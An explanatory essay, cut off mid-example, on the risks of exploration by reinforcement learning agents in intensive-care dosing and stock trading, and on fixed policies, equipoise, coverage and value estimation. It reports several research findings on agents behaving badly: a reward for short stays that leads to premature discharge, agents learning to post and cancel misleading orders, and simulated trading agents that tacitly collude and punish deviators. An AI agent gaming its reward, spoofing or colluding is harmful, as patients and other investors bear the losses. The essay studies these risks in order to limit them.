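# The risk of exploration in medical treatment and automated trading, and the use of fixed policies

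## How a learning agent explores, and what it means to fix its policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns how to act from the results of its own actions, without being given the correct answer for each case. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts how it chooses actions to increase its total score over time. Researchers have trained programs this way to play board games, move robots and cool buildings. They have also applied the method to drug dosing in intensive care and to the sale of large blocks of shares.

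To learn this way, an agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In a board game, a bad trial can lose the game. In a hospital it can kill a patient, and in a live market it can lose large sums before anyone notices the error. People who build agents for medicine and trading therefore usually fix the agent's policy, the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation, before the system goes into use and don't change it while the system runs. A fixed policy avoids the danger of live trial and error, but it may be wrong from the start or go out of date, and the team needs a way to detect that without experimenting.

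### One patient and one sell order

Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Every few hours, intensive care staff decide how much intravenous fluid to give a patient with sepsis and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The *state* is the description of the patient used to make the decision: blood pressure, laboratory results, age and earlier doses. The *action* is the pair of doses. The *reward* is the number that scores the result. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple scheme from sepsis research: +100 if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies, and no reward before then.

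In *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution* (2023), an agent has 30 minutes to sell shares equal to 0.5% of the previous day's trading volume, and it decides at the start of each minute what orders to place. The state would include the minutes left, the shares left and the prices buyers are offering. An action might be a market order, which sells at once at the best price available, or a limit order, which waits for a buyer at a stated price or better. The score compares the agent's average sale price with the average market price over the half hour. If the market averaged $100.00 and the agent got $99.95, the cost is 0.05%, or $5,000 on a $10 million order.

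The *value* of a state is the total reward to expect from that point on if the agent follows a given policy. In symbols, for a policy π and a state s,

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E means the average over everything that might happen, the r's are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With the ±100 scheme and no discounting (γ = 1), a patient with an 85% chance of survival has a value of 85 − 15 = 70. Under a better dosing rule the same patient might have a 90% chance and a value of 80. So value always belongs to a state and a policy together.

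Value matters more than the immediate reward because actions have delayed effects. Extra fluid may raise a patient's blood pressure now but flood the lungs tomorrow. Selling fast in the first minute may get a decent price for those shares but push down the price of the rest. The reward, which people choose, also matters. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that an agent rewarded for short hospital stays may learn to discharge people too early.

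### What exploration costs

Suppose an agent must choose between treatments A and B for 1,000 patients, one after another, and its estimates so far favour A. Under a common scheme, it gives A 90% of the time and picks at random the other 10%. Of the 100 patients whose treatment is picked at random, half get A and 50 get B, the treatment the agent rates lower. If A really saves 80% of patients and B saves 70%, exploration causes about five extra deaths.

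But the estimates may be wrong. A treatment that truly saves 80% of patients will, by chance, save six or fewer of its first ten about one time in eight. Suppose this has happened to B, while A, which truly saves 70%, has saved seven in ten so far. An agent that always picks the treatment with the best record will now give A to everybody. This causes about 100 avoidable deaths per thousand patients, and no result will correct the mistake, because B gets no more patients. If the agent instead chose at random 10% of the time, about 50 of every thousand patients would get B, and their results would usually reveal the mistake.

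This is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, where exploitation means acting on the best current estimate. The example's five deaths against a hundred make exploration look better than it is. Particular patients bear the risk of those five deaths for the benefit of later ones, and whether anyone may ask that of them depends on how unsure experts are about the two treatments. A and B were also both reasonable, whereas a dosing agent chooses among many combinations, and a random choice may mean giving no fluid to a patient in shock.

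The 5% figure is also misleading when treatment takes several steps, because it applies to each decision. A patient who needs twelve decisions has a 46% chance of receiving at least one lower-ranked action, and for a sell order with thirty decisions the chance is 79%.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write that clinicians would find it hard enough to use a fully trained policy on a patient, and that deploying a partly trained one "would be out of the question". Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, gives a financial example from Meta, which trained an agent to bid in ad auctions with advertisers' money. Meta kept under-trained policies off live traffic because even slightly poor bidding could lose millions of dollars within hours. When its engineers added small random changes, typically about 5%, to the existing bids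 in live traffic, performance fell by about half a percent over the two weeks of data collection. Ad auctions differ from stock exchanges, but I would expect a similar level of concern wherever a program spends real money quickly.

### What stays fixed in a fixed policy

A fixed policy still responds to the patient or the market, but it does so by a rule that stays the same. A crude policy for a vasopressor would raise the dose one step if mean blood pressure is below 65, lower it one step if the pressure is above 75, and otherwise leave it alone. Two patients on this rule will get different doses, and the same patient's dose may change between noon and four o'clock. A crude policy for the sell order would sell a thirtieth of the shares each minute, hold back whenever the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices is more than twice its normal size, and sell whatever is left in the last minute.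 It will place quite different orders on a calm day and a wild day.

A fixed policy does not learn from one case to the next. If the last forty patients on the vasopressor rule did badly, the forty-first still gets the same dose that earlier patients got in the same state. The rule stays the same until a person withdraws or replaces it.

A fixed policy can respond to a patient's progress without learning. The rule "If the first drug has not worked after six hours, add the second" is fixed because the patient's history is part of the state. A fixed policy can also explore by choosing at random, as long as the odds stay the same. For example, it might toss a fair coin between two acceptable treatments. Meta collected data in this way. Its engineers ran the existing bidding rule with random noise of a set size, learned better settings from the resulting records, and then put only the retuned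 rule into production.

### Four arrangements that people confuse

Several quite different set-ups get described as "safe" or "controlled" learning. They differ in what may change, when, and on whose authority.

| Arrangement | What may change | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive learning | The estimate of the policy's value, never the policy | As results arrive | The program updates the estimate; people decide whether to keep the policy |
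| Offline learning, then a frozen policy | The whole policy, but only between versions | Before release | The team that trains it and whoever approves the release |
| A short menu of permitted actions | The menu; the choice within it depends on the other arrangements | When its owners revise it | Clinicians or risk managers |
| Learning in use, with limits on exploration | The policy, inside set limits | During use, on a set schedule | The program makes each change; people set the limits beforehand |

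Gao (2021), in *Lecture 20 on Reinforcement Learning 1*, defines passive learning as learning the expected value of a fixed policy while following it. The name is slightly misleading because the agent still treats patients or sells shares. For the sepsis patient, passive learning would estimate how often people in this state survive under the current dosing rule, but it would give no direct evidence about any other rule.

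In offline learning, the agent trains on existing records without adding to them, and its policy goes into use only after training ends. Zhao finds that most reinforcement learning in healthcare is offline, because unsafe exploration is unacceptable. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise trains a policy on a fixed dataset and then runs the finished policy on simulated patients.

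Wei, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Predictions and Control for Limit Order Books*, built a model of the market from past data and let their agent learn by trading inside it. The agent could explore freely there because a bad trade in the model loses no money. The risk is then that the model may not behave like the market.

"Offline" describes how people obtained a policy, and "frozen" describes whether it changes during use. Neither implies the other. A committee of doctors can write a fixed policy without machine learning, and a team can let a policy learned offline keep learning during use.

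A menu limits which actions an agent can take but doesn't determine whether it keeps learning. The sepsis agents that Riachi and colleagues review can set only fluids and vasopressors, and the review also describes a stricter method that confines an agent to actions already taken in the same state. But an agent that picks at random among three permitted doses is still exploring, and its preference among them may change from day to day. A frozen policy, by contrast, has stopped learning but could be free to choose any dose in the pharmacy. The menu rules out the worst single actions but still allows a bad sequence of individually acceptable ones, such as a moderate dose of fluid given far too many times.

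Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, is a well-documented example of an agent that learns while in use. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its trial, which enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm chose whether to send each person a prompt. Every Sunday morning, it automatically updated its policy using all the data so far.

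The policy could change during the trial, but the researchers fixed the procedure for changing it in advance and registered it. A university ethics board approved the study protocol, and if the software failed to build a schedule of prompts, each prompt was sent or withheld with equal probability. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that a pilot with ten people came first. These arrangements were acceptable largely because the worst thing the agent could do was send an unwanted notification. Zhao also makes permission to learn during use depend on reversibility. A low-stakes message can support cautious learning in use, while a drug or a device may need evidence beforehand and close oversight.

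The second and fourth arrangements are more alike than they look. The Oralytics policy stayed fixed between its Sunday updates, and a hospital that retrains its frozen policy every quarter also has a policy that changes over the years. The arrangements differ in whether a person must approve each new version before it reaches a patient, and in whether the agent chooses some actions in order to learn from the results. Whatever the vendor calls a system, anyone approving it should ask about both.

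### Behaviour policy and coverage

A team that learns from records depends on the choices recorded in them, and the policy that produced those choices is called the *behaviour policy*. On a trading desk it may be an earlier algorithm whose code is on file, but in a hospital nobody wrote the policy down. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) describes the hospital's policy as a mixture of clinicians' decisions, organisational defaults and the peculiarities of individual patients.

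*Coverage* is how often the records contain a given action in a given situation. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 sepsis patients, of whom 400 had dangerously low blood pressure, and doctors gave a vasopressor to 396 of those. The evidence on withholding the drug in that state comes from only four patients. If doctors had given it to all 400, there would be no direct evidence, and a program could only estimate the effect of withholding it by extrapolating from other patients or other doses. Zhao observes that a larger dataset may not help, since millions of records can include almost no examples of a rare action in a rare state. Doctors also avoid what they think is dangerous, so the most harmful actions tend to have the fewest records.

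Riachi and colleagues describe a sepsis project in which gaps in the patient records misled a learning agent. The reward penalised signs of organ failure, and the learned policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the most severely ill. In the records, these patients had received strong treatment but still scored badly because they were so sick. The records held no comparable patients who had gone without treatment, so the agent could not learn that leaving them untreated might be worse. Exploration would have supplied those cases, but it would have meant undertreating some of the sickest patients.

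When actions are missing from the records, good treatments can go unnoticed as well as bad ones. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that if the records don't include the situations that yield high rewards, an offline method may be unable to discover them, and that the algorithm cannot fix this.

The records also have to cover the situations a new policy would lead to. Rawat simulated a shop choosing among six discount levels, with customers who come to expect the discounts they have seen. In one set of records, the shop chose discounts at random, so every level was well represented. The best policy was never to discount. It spent 75% of its time among customers whose expectations were in the lowest 1% of those records. Random discounting had hardly ever produced such customers. The same problem arises in medicine and trading. Two days on a new dosing rule can bring a patient to a condition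 that no one in the records was ever in, and a firm that has always sold in small pieces has no record of how the market behaves after it makes a large sale.

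## Judging whether an untested action may be tried

The sepsis agent's estimates might favour a high dose of vasopressor with very little fluid for a kind of patient to whom no doctor in the records gave that combination, or the trading agent's estimates might favour selling a third of the order in the first minute, which the firm has never done. Somebody has to decide whether the agent may try it. Five questions cover most of what that person needs to know: whether the harm is reversible, who bears it and whether they have agreed, how soon an error would show, how many trials it would take to learn anything, and whether the team can cap the loss. It makes sense to ask them in that order, because an experiment that could permanently harm people who never agreed to it is a bad one even if it is quick and inexpensive.

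### Is the harm reversible?

Whether a mistake can be reversed depends on both the treatment and the patient's state. A vasopressor wears off within minutes once a nurse stops the infusion, so a slightly high dose usually does no lasting damage if someone is watching. Excess fluid, however, can take days to leave the lungs, and an hour of very low blood pressure may permanently injure the kidneys. A patient close to death may also not survive a mistake that a stronger patient would. Similarly, a trading firm that sells shares too cheaply can buy them back at a small loss and recover the money later, unless it has lost all its capital and can no longer trade.

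A *trap* is a state with no way back, and averages can hide the risk of entering one. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route makes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a lifetime total of about 8,900 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and continues to earn points.

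Most mathematical guarantees about exploration assume *ergodicity*, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes this as assuming that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present the assumption as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in practice. A robot helicopter that is learning to fly, for example, can't recover from a crash.

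Moldovan and Abbeel put a condition on the policy instead. Choose a home state, s₀, and imagine that someone recalls the agent at an unannounced time T, when it is in state S_T. The exploring policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy for which

E[probability of reaching s₀ from S_T] ≥ δ,

where the average E covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. With δ = 0.98, the agent could get home 98% of the time.

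They also show why three simpler conditions fail. A list of forbidden states and actions is not enough, because an action may be safe once and fatal when repeated. A menu of permitted doses has the same weakness. It is also not enough for a way back to exist in every world the agent considers possible, because the agent may not know which world it is in. If one of two antidotes works and the other kills, a doctor who doesn't know which is which has no safe way to give the poison. Planning with the average of the possible worlds fails too, because a plan can look safe on average and still be fatal in half of those worlds.

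Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case, so the algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can compute. "Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" tests it on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars, using real height data. A rover with no safety condition soon got stuck in a crater. A rover required to keep at least a 98% chance of being able to return (δ = 0.98) removed more than twice as much uncertainty about the terrain, and one with δ = 0.70 removed eleven times as much. No policy could guarantee that the rover would be able to return. A space agency might accept a 2% risk of losing a rover, but in intensive care the same risk could mean that one patient in fifty never recovers from the experiment.

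*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a related method in which the agent starts from points known to be safe and explores outwards. Doctors do much the same when they test a new drug at a low dose and raise it in steps. The approach depends on similar doses having similar effects.

### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a harsher result. Their subject is an agent with a very strong guarantee, *asymptotic optimality*. In every environment that follows computable probabilities, the value of the agent's policy must approach the best value available from wherever the agent then is. (An agent in a trap can meet this standard, since nothing better is available from there.)

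The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it tries some course of action ten times with bad results and then gives it up for good. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen, but in it the eleventh try brings the maximum reward forever. The agent cannot rule that world out, so it must try again to meet the guarantee, and the same argument applies after every further failure.

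If one of these courses of action has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε = 1%, the chance of surviving 500 tries is less than 1%. The agent can escape only if it becomes unable to reach destruction, and Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with that limitation as "incapacitated".

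The theorem rests on assumptions that fit a clinic and a trading firm to different degrees.

| Assumption | Clinic | Trading firm |
|---|---|---|
| The guarantee must hold in every computable world | Does not fit: pharmacology already rules out most such worlds | Does not fit: the firm wants a profit, not the best conceivable policy |
| There is no restart after a disaster | True for the patient, false for the agent, which gets a new patient | True: losses carry over to the next trade |
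| Near-maximum reward for ever is impossible ("No Heaven") | Fits: some patients die under any policy | Fits |
| Destruction stays within reach | Fits for each patient, unless dose limits prevent it | Fits if the agent can stake all the capital |

The theorem rules out a specification that sounds reasonable, that the agent must eventually find the best policy whatever the world is like. It does not show that every learning agent ends in disaster, because no hospital or firm needs the guarantee in the first row, and the result concerns unlimited time. A limit that makes bankruptcy impossible would count as incapacitation in the theorem, though a risk manager wants such a limit.

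The row on restarts shows that the usual theory can leave patients unprotected. A dosing agent whose patient dies records a score of −100 and moves on to the next patient. Because the agent can continue after a death, the standard guarantees that its long-run score will be good may well apply. Those guarantees don't protect any particular patient, so the hospital has to add that protection separately, for example by requiring that each patient be able to recover from whatever the agent tries.

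An agent without the guarantee can decide that it has explored enough. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one button always pays 0.5. A second pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that it will never pay. At first, trying the second button once raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the button will never pay, and another try is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying it and won't find out if it starts paying at step 101.

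Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop exploring, and they propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor such as a surgeon or a pilot. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. Mentee is only as safe as its mentor, and as defined it is an idealisation that considers every computable world.

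### Who bears the harm, and have they agreed?

A doctor's duty to the current patient comes before the benefit of exploration to later patients, so a doctor can't give someone a worse dose just to learn how much worse it is. Randomized trials raise the same problem, which researchers usually address by requiring *equipoise*, real uncertainty among experts about which of two treatments is better.

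The philosopher Benjamin Freedman set out the standard version of equipoise in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987). He argued that equipoise exists when the expert community disagrees about which treatment is better and the trial could settle the disagreement. A doctor who prefers treatment A may then enrol patients in good conscience, because equally competent colleagues would give them B. If equipoise instead required each doctor to find the evidence exactly balanced, a hunch or a few early results would destroy it, and almost no trial could finish.

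Requiring equipoise rules out most of the experiments a learning agent could run. Intensive care doctors have long disagreed about whether to start vasopressors early or give more fluid first, so a hospital might let an agent choose between those at random. But doctors agree that a patient in shock should not be denied both, so the agent could not test that. Equipoise also ends once the results clearly favour one dose. A program that still gives the other dose to 5% of patients after that is giving them a treatment the hospital knows to be worse.

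Consent is hard to get in intensive care. Patients with sepsis are often confused or sedated, and the first decisions can't wait for a relative to arrive. US rules allow some emergency research without consent, but only if the patient's condition is life-threatening, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, the research offers participants a prospect of direct benefit, and the researchers consult the community first. Trying random doses that nobody expects to help would not meet the direct-benefit requirement.

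Franklin Miller and Howard Brody (2003) reject equipoise as a requirement. They argue that research is a different activity from treatment, and that it is ethical if the risks are reasonable, the participants consent and the results are worth having. On this view, an agent could try a dose that most experts think is slightly inferior. But the view relies more heavily on consent, which these patients are among the least able to give.

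Routine care is often an experiment too, but one that nobody records properly, which is a good argument against forbidding all such experiments. The paediatrician Richard Smithells complained in the 1970s that he needed permission to give a new drug to half of his patients but not to all of them. In the 1980s, many doctors gave drugs such as flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo (Echt and colleagues, 1991).

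Suppose that 20% of patients die on treatment A and 22% on treatment B, and that doctors already split patients evenly between them. Of every 13,200 patients, 6,600 get B, and 132 more of them die than if they had been given A. A trial that assigned the same patients by coin toss would have the same expected number of deaths, and afterwards doctors would know to stop using B.

This argument covers only treatments already in use, and even for those it does not remove the need for consent. In the SUPPORT trial, American hospitals randomly assigned about 1,300 very premature babies to a lower or a higher target for blood oxygen, both within the range doctors already used. In the lower group, 19.9% died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the higher group. In 2013, the federal office that oversees research on human subjects criticised the consent forms for failing to describe the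 foreseeable risks. The argument also does not support trying a dose that no doctor would choose, which is often the kind an agent most needs to try to fill the gaps in its records.

### Borrowed money and trial orders

Experimenting seems easier to justify when a trading firm uses its own capital, because its owners have agreed to take the risk. A fund's clients may have agreed to an investment strategy without agreeing to pay for experiments. When a firm trades with borrowed money, its lenders can lose money too. A firm with $1 million of its own that borrows $9 million to hold $10 million of shares has *leverage* of ten to one. A 10% fall in the shares wipes out the firm's $1 million, and a 15% fall also costs its lenders $500,000.

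Lenders require *margin*, a deposit against losses, and sell the position if the deposit runs low. These forced sales can push the price down and set off further forced sales at firms that had no part in the experiment. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, note that liquidation is discontinuous in perpetual futures, contracts without an expiry date that are common in cryptocurrency trading. A leveraged position can disappear in one step, leaving no time to correct a mistake.

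Trial orders can also mislead people. Suppose an agent studies other traders by posting a large offer to sell, watching how the price moves, and cancelling before anyone buys. Even if nobody at the firm means to deceive them, other traders see a supply of shares that isn't really for sale, and some may accept a lower price because of it.

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation largely by effect. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. American futures law bans *spoofing*, which means bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. The rule requires no intent beyond that, so a purely scientific motive may not help designers who never meant a trial order to be filled.

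The American rule is harder to apply when the designers reward profit and the agent learns by trial and error that posting and cancelling orders is profitable, because no person intended any particular cancellation. Other traders still lose just as much. It is sensible to prevent the agent from placing any order that the firm would be unwilling to have filled, and to monitor how often the agent cancels.

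### Learning traders that come to collude

Some harms appear only when several learning agents trade with one another. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market with two speculators that learn by Q-learning. This method keeps a table with an estimated value, Q, for each action x in each state s. After every trade it adjusts one entry, which with their settings meant

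new Q(s, x) = 0.99 × old Q(s, x) + 0.01 × [profit + 0.95 × the best Q in the next state].

In each round the speculators trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. Both know its true value, and each chooses one of 15 order sizes. They trade against *noise traders*, who buy and sell at random, and against investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders. If the speculators trade heavily on what they know, the price moves towards the true value and their profit shrinks. Both would earn more if they both held back, but either could gain for a round by trading more.

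The speculators could not communicate and were not programmed to cooperate. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each market setting and measured collusion on a scale from 0, the profit under competition, to 1, the profit of a perfect cartel. Collusion averaged about 0.75 when there was little noise in the market. This raised profit only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel of two would earn just an eighth or so more than two competitors.

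Dou and colleagues then tested what sustained the profits. After the speculators had finished learning, the researchers disturbed the price with an outside order. A disturbance equal to about 0.25% of a speculator's usual order had no effect. After disturbances of 2.5% to 15%, both speculators traded aggressively in the next round, as if to punish a cheat, and more weakly in the round after that. When the researchers removed the previous price from the information the speculators could use, the collusive profit fell to zero, which is good evidence that the speculators' reactions to price were sustaining it.

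In a very noisy market the speculators also earned more than they would have by competing, but neither reacted when the other deviated. They earned more because both made the same learning error. When a large order did badly by chance, the agent gave it a very low value in its table, stopped using it and never corrected the estimate. An overestimate after a lucky result did get corrected, because the agent kept placing large orders until the estimate fell to the true value. Over time both agents gave up large orders, much as an agent might give up treatment B after an unlucky first ten patients.

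In the low-noise market, each speculator earned about 54 units a round at the expense of the investors who ignored news, who lost about 108. Collusion accounts for roughly 10 of those 108 units. The investors would have lost the rest under competition too, because the speculators were better informed.

The latest version is the July 2025 working paper, which the *American Economic Review* has asked Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) argues that studying each algorithm in isolation is not enough, because the other algorithms are part of its environment. Goldstein also describes a follow-up with agents that plan ahead. These agents learned to buy together, which created bubbles, and then to sell out together, which caused crash-like falls. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*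 reports that they too did this without communication or shared intent.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that "collusion" means having a secret agreement and that, according to the abstract of the paper by Dou and colleagues, there was none. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour instead, and they acknowledge that antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent. The label matters a great deal in court, but it does not change how much the other investors lose.

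The choice of algorithm matters more to anyone building such a system. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites several studies that trace high prices among Q-learning agents to flaws in the learning process, and another in which pricing agents built on deep neural networks settled closer to competitive prices. In the pricing games in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), Q-learning agents typically earned profits about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, while two other learning methods settled at competitive prices. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) argues that high profits alone don't establish collusion, so it looks for punishing responses among agents that execute large orders.

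Freezing the policies would not have prevented this. The simulated speculators had already stopped changing their strategies when the researchers disturbed the price, and they punished anyway. Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train trading agents in simulated markets before using them, so a frozen policy could carry this behavior into real trading. It is less clear that policies from separate firms would coordinate this way, because the simulated speculators had learned against each other for at least 20 million rounds.

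### How soon would an error show, and how many trials would it take?

A vasopressor changes blood pressure within minutes, but researchers often count deaths from sepsis after 28 or 90 days. A unit that treats 40 sepsis patients a month will have treated about 120 under a new rule before it has the first 90-day result. A trading firm learns the price of a sale on an exchange almost at once, but losses can mount just as fast. In 2012, faulty software cost the broker Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour.

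A single result also says little, because luck affects it. The number of patients needed in each group to tell a death rate p₁ from a death rate p₂ is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For rates of 20% and 22%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3316 / 0.0004, or about 6,500 patients per group. A standard correction for counting whole patients raises this to about 6,600. A hospital with 500 suitable patients a year would need 26 years to fill both groups. Telling 20% from 30% would take only about 300 patients per group, so an experiment can detect a large harm much sooner than a modest one.

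That is one comparison between two treatments, and a learning agent faces many more. The AI Clinician, a sepsis project (Komorowski and colleagues, 2018), sorted patients into 750 states and doses into 25 combinations, giving a table of 750 × 25 = 18,750 cells. Ten tries per cell would take 187,500 treatment decisions, and 6,600 tries per cell would take about 124 million. A good model can greatly reduce these numbers by applying results from one cell to similar ones. But this assumes the cells are similar, and that assumption is least reliable for rare patients and extreme doses.

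Simulated agents can try an action a very large number of times. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, speculators tried each order size about 1.3 million times during random exploration, and sessions lasted between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round a second during American trading hours, the shortest session would take more than three years.

A trading desk can still collect results faster than a hospital. Suppose two selling policies differ in average cost by 0.01% of an order's value, or $1,000 on a $10 million order, and the cost of a single order varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.20%. The matching formula, 7.84 × 2 × (0.20 / 0.01)², gives about 6,300 orders per policy. A desk that handles 100 orders a day would finish testing both policies in about six months, though the market may have changed by then.

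### Can the team cap the loss?

A firm can limit how much money it risks, and the limit can matter more than the odds. Baumann and colleagues discuss a repeated bet on a fair coin, in which heads adds 50% to the stake and tails removes 40%. The average gain is 5% a round. But someone who stakes everything each round and gets one head and one tail ends with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the starting sum, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average across all players is 131 times the starting sum, while the typical player has about 0.5% of it. A few very large winners raise the average, but a firm plays only once and is more likely to end up near the typical result.

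Baumann and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on this bet. It did better than staking everything, but ended with less than it started with. The algorithm was trained to maximize the average return, which is the wrong goal for a single player.

Betting a smaller share of the money fixes the problem. A player who bets a quarter of their money each round has 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125 times as much after a head and a tail. That is a gain of about 0.6% a round, and no other fixed fraction gives faster growth. If the player bets half each round, the typical result is no gain or loss, and with any larger fraction the money typically shrinks. A player who borrows enough to bet twice their capital keeps only 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 of it after a head and a tail.

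For the sell order, the firm could let the agent try its new policy on $10,000 of shares instead of $10 million. If the firm already owns the shares, it could then lose at most $10,000. But small orders hardly move the price, so they give little evidence about market impact, the effect of the firm's own orders on the price. An automatic instruction to stop trading after a set loss limits losses less reliably than a small stake, because the price may jump past the limit.

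In intensive care, a maximum dose rules out the worst errors but can't limit the harm to a patient who reacts badly. The hospital can, however, limit the number of patients exposed to a new treatment rule. Suppose 20% of patients normally die, and the hospital will abandon the new rule if at least eight of the first 20 patients on it die. The hospital would then have a 58% chance of stopping a rule that doubles the death rate to 40%, and a 3% chance of stopping one that leaves it unchanged. Lowering the threshold to seven deaths raises those chances to 75% and 9%. Neither threshold is likely to stop a rule that raises the death rate from 20% to 22%.

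## Learning what a fixed policy is worth

A hospital that rules out experiments can still learn how well its current protocol works, because every patient on the protocol adds a result. This is passive learning, and it adds no risk beyond that of the protocol itself.

Suppose the staff of a ward always follow one protocol and class each patient every morning as stable or unstable. By the next morning, a stable patient has gone home (probability 0.7), is still stable (0.2) or has become unstable (0.1). An unstable patient has become stable (0.5), is still unstable (0.3) or has died (0.2). The reward is 1 when a patient goes home and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the value of a state is the chance that a patient in it will eventually go home. The agent doesn't know these probabilities, so it has to learn the values from the patients it sees.

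### Averaging outcomes

The simplest method is to wait until each patient leaves or dies, then average the results for everyone who was ever in a given state. Textbooks call this *Monte Carlo estimation* or *direct utility estimation*. A patient who was stable, then unstable, then stable again before going home counts as a 1 in the average for each of the two states.

When rewards arrive along the way, the agent averages the total reward that follows each visit to a state. Fjellheim's lecture *Reinforcement Learning*, based on the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, gives the example of an agent on a grid that loses 0.04 per step and receives 1 at the goal. On its first run it takes seven steps, so the total from the starting square is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. It visits one square twice, with 0.76 and then 0.84 still to come, so the average for that square is 0.80.

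On the ward, 100 patients who arrive stable would give an estimate near 0.96 with a standard error of about 0.02. The estimate for unstable patients would have a standard error of about 0.13, because only one stable patient in eight ever becomes unstable and the agent would have only 12 or 13 results to average.

The agent also has to wait for the results, and its estimate can be wrong if it doesn't wait for all of them. Nobody who arrives stable can die before the second day, so an average over stays that ended on the first day would show 100% survival.

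### Estimating the rates and solving for the values

A *model-based* method, which Russell and Norvig call adaptive dynamic programming, counts how often patients move from each state to each other state. Suppose the counts happen to match the true rates. The value of a state must equal the average value of wherever the patient goes next, which gives two equations:

V(stable) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × V(stable) + 0.1 × V(unstable)

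V(unstable) = 0.5 × V(stable) + 0.3 × V(unstable) + 0.2 × 0

The second equation simplifies to V(unstable) = (0.5 / 0.7) × V(stable), or about 0.714 × V(stable). Substituting this into the first gives V(stable) = 0.7 / 0.7286 = 0.961 and V(unstable) = 0.686. About 4% of stable patients and 31% of unstable ones will die on the ward under this protocol.

These equations are linear because the policy is fixed. Fjellheim notes that an agent looking for the best policy would have to take a maximum over actions in each equation, which makes the equations harder to solve. The number of operations needed to solve the linear equations grows as n³, where n is the number of states. For the AI Clinician's 750 patient states, that is roughly 420 million operations, a trivial amount for a modern computer.

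The rates also show that a stable patient will stay 1.6 days on average and an unstable one 2.5 days, which helps whoever manages the beds.

### Correcting each estimate with the next one

*Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, neither waits for the final outcome nor keeps a table of rates. Each time a patient moves from state s to state s′ with reward r, the agent makes the correction

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

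The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one that accounts for what just happened. The *step size* α, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate.

Suppose the current estimates are 0.90 for stable and 0.60 for unstable, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1. A stable patient becomes unstable overnight. The new estimate for stable patients is

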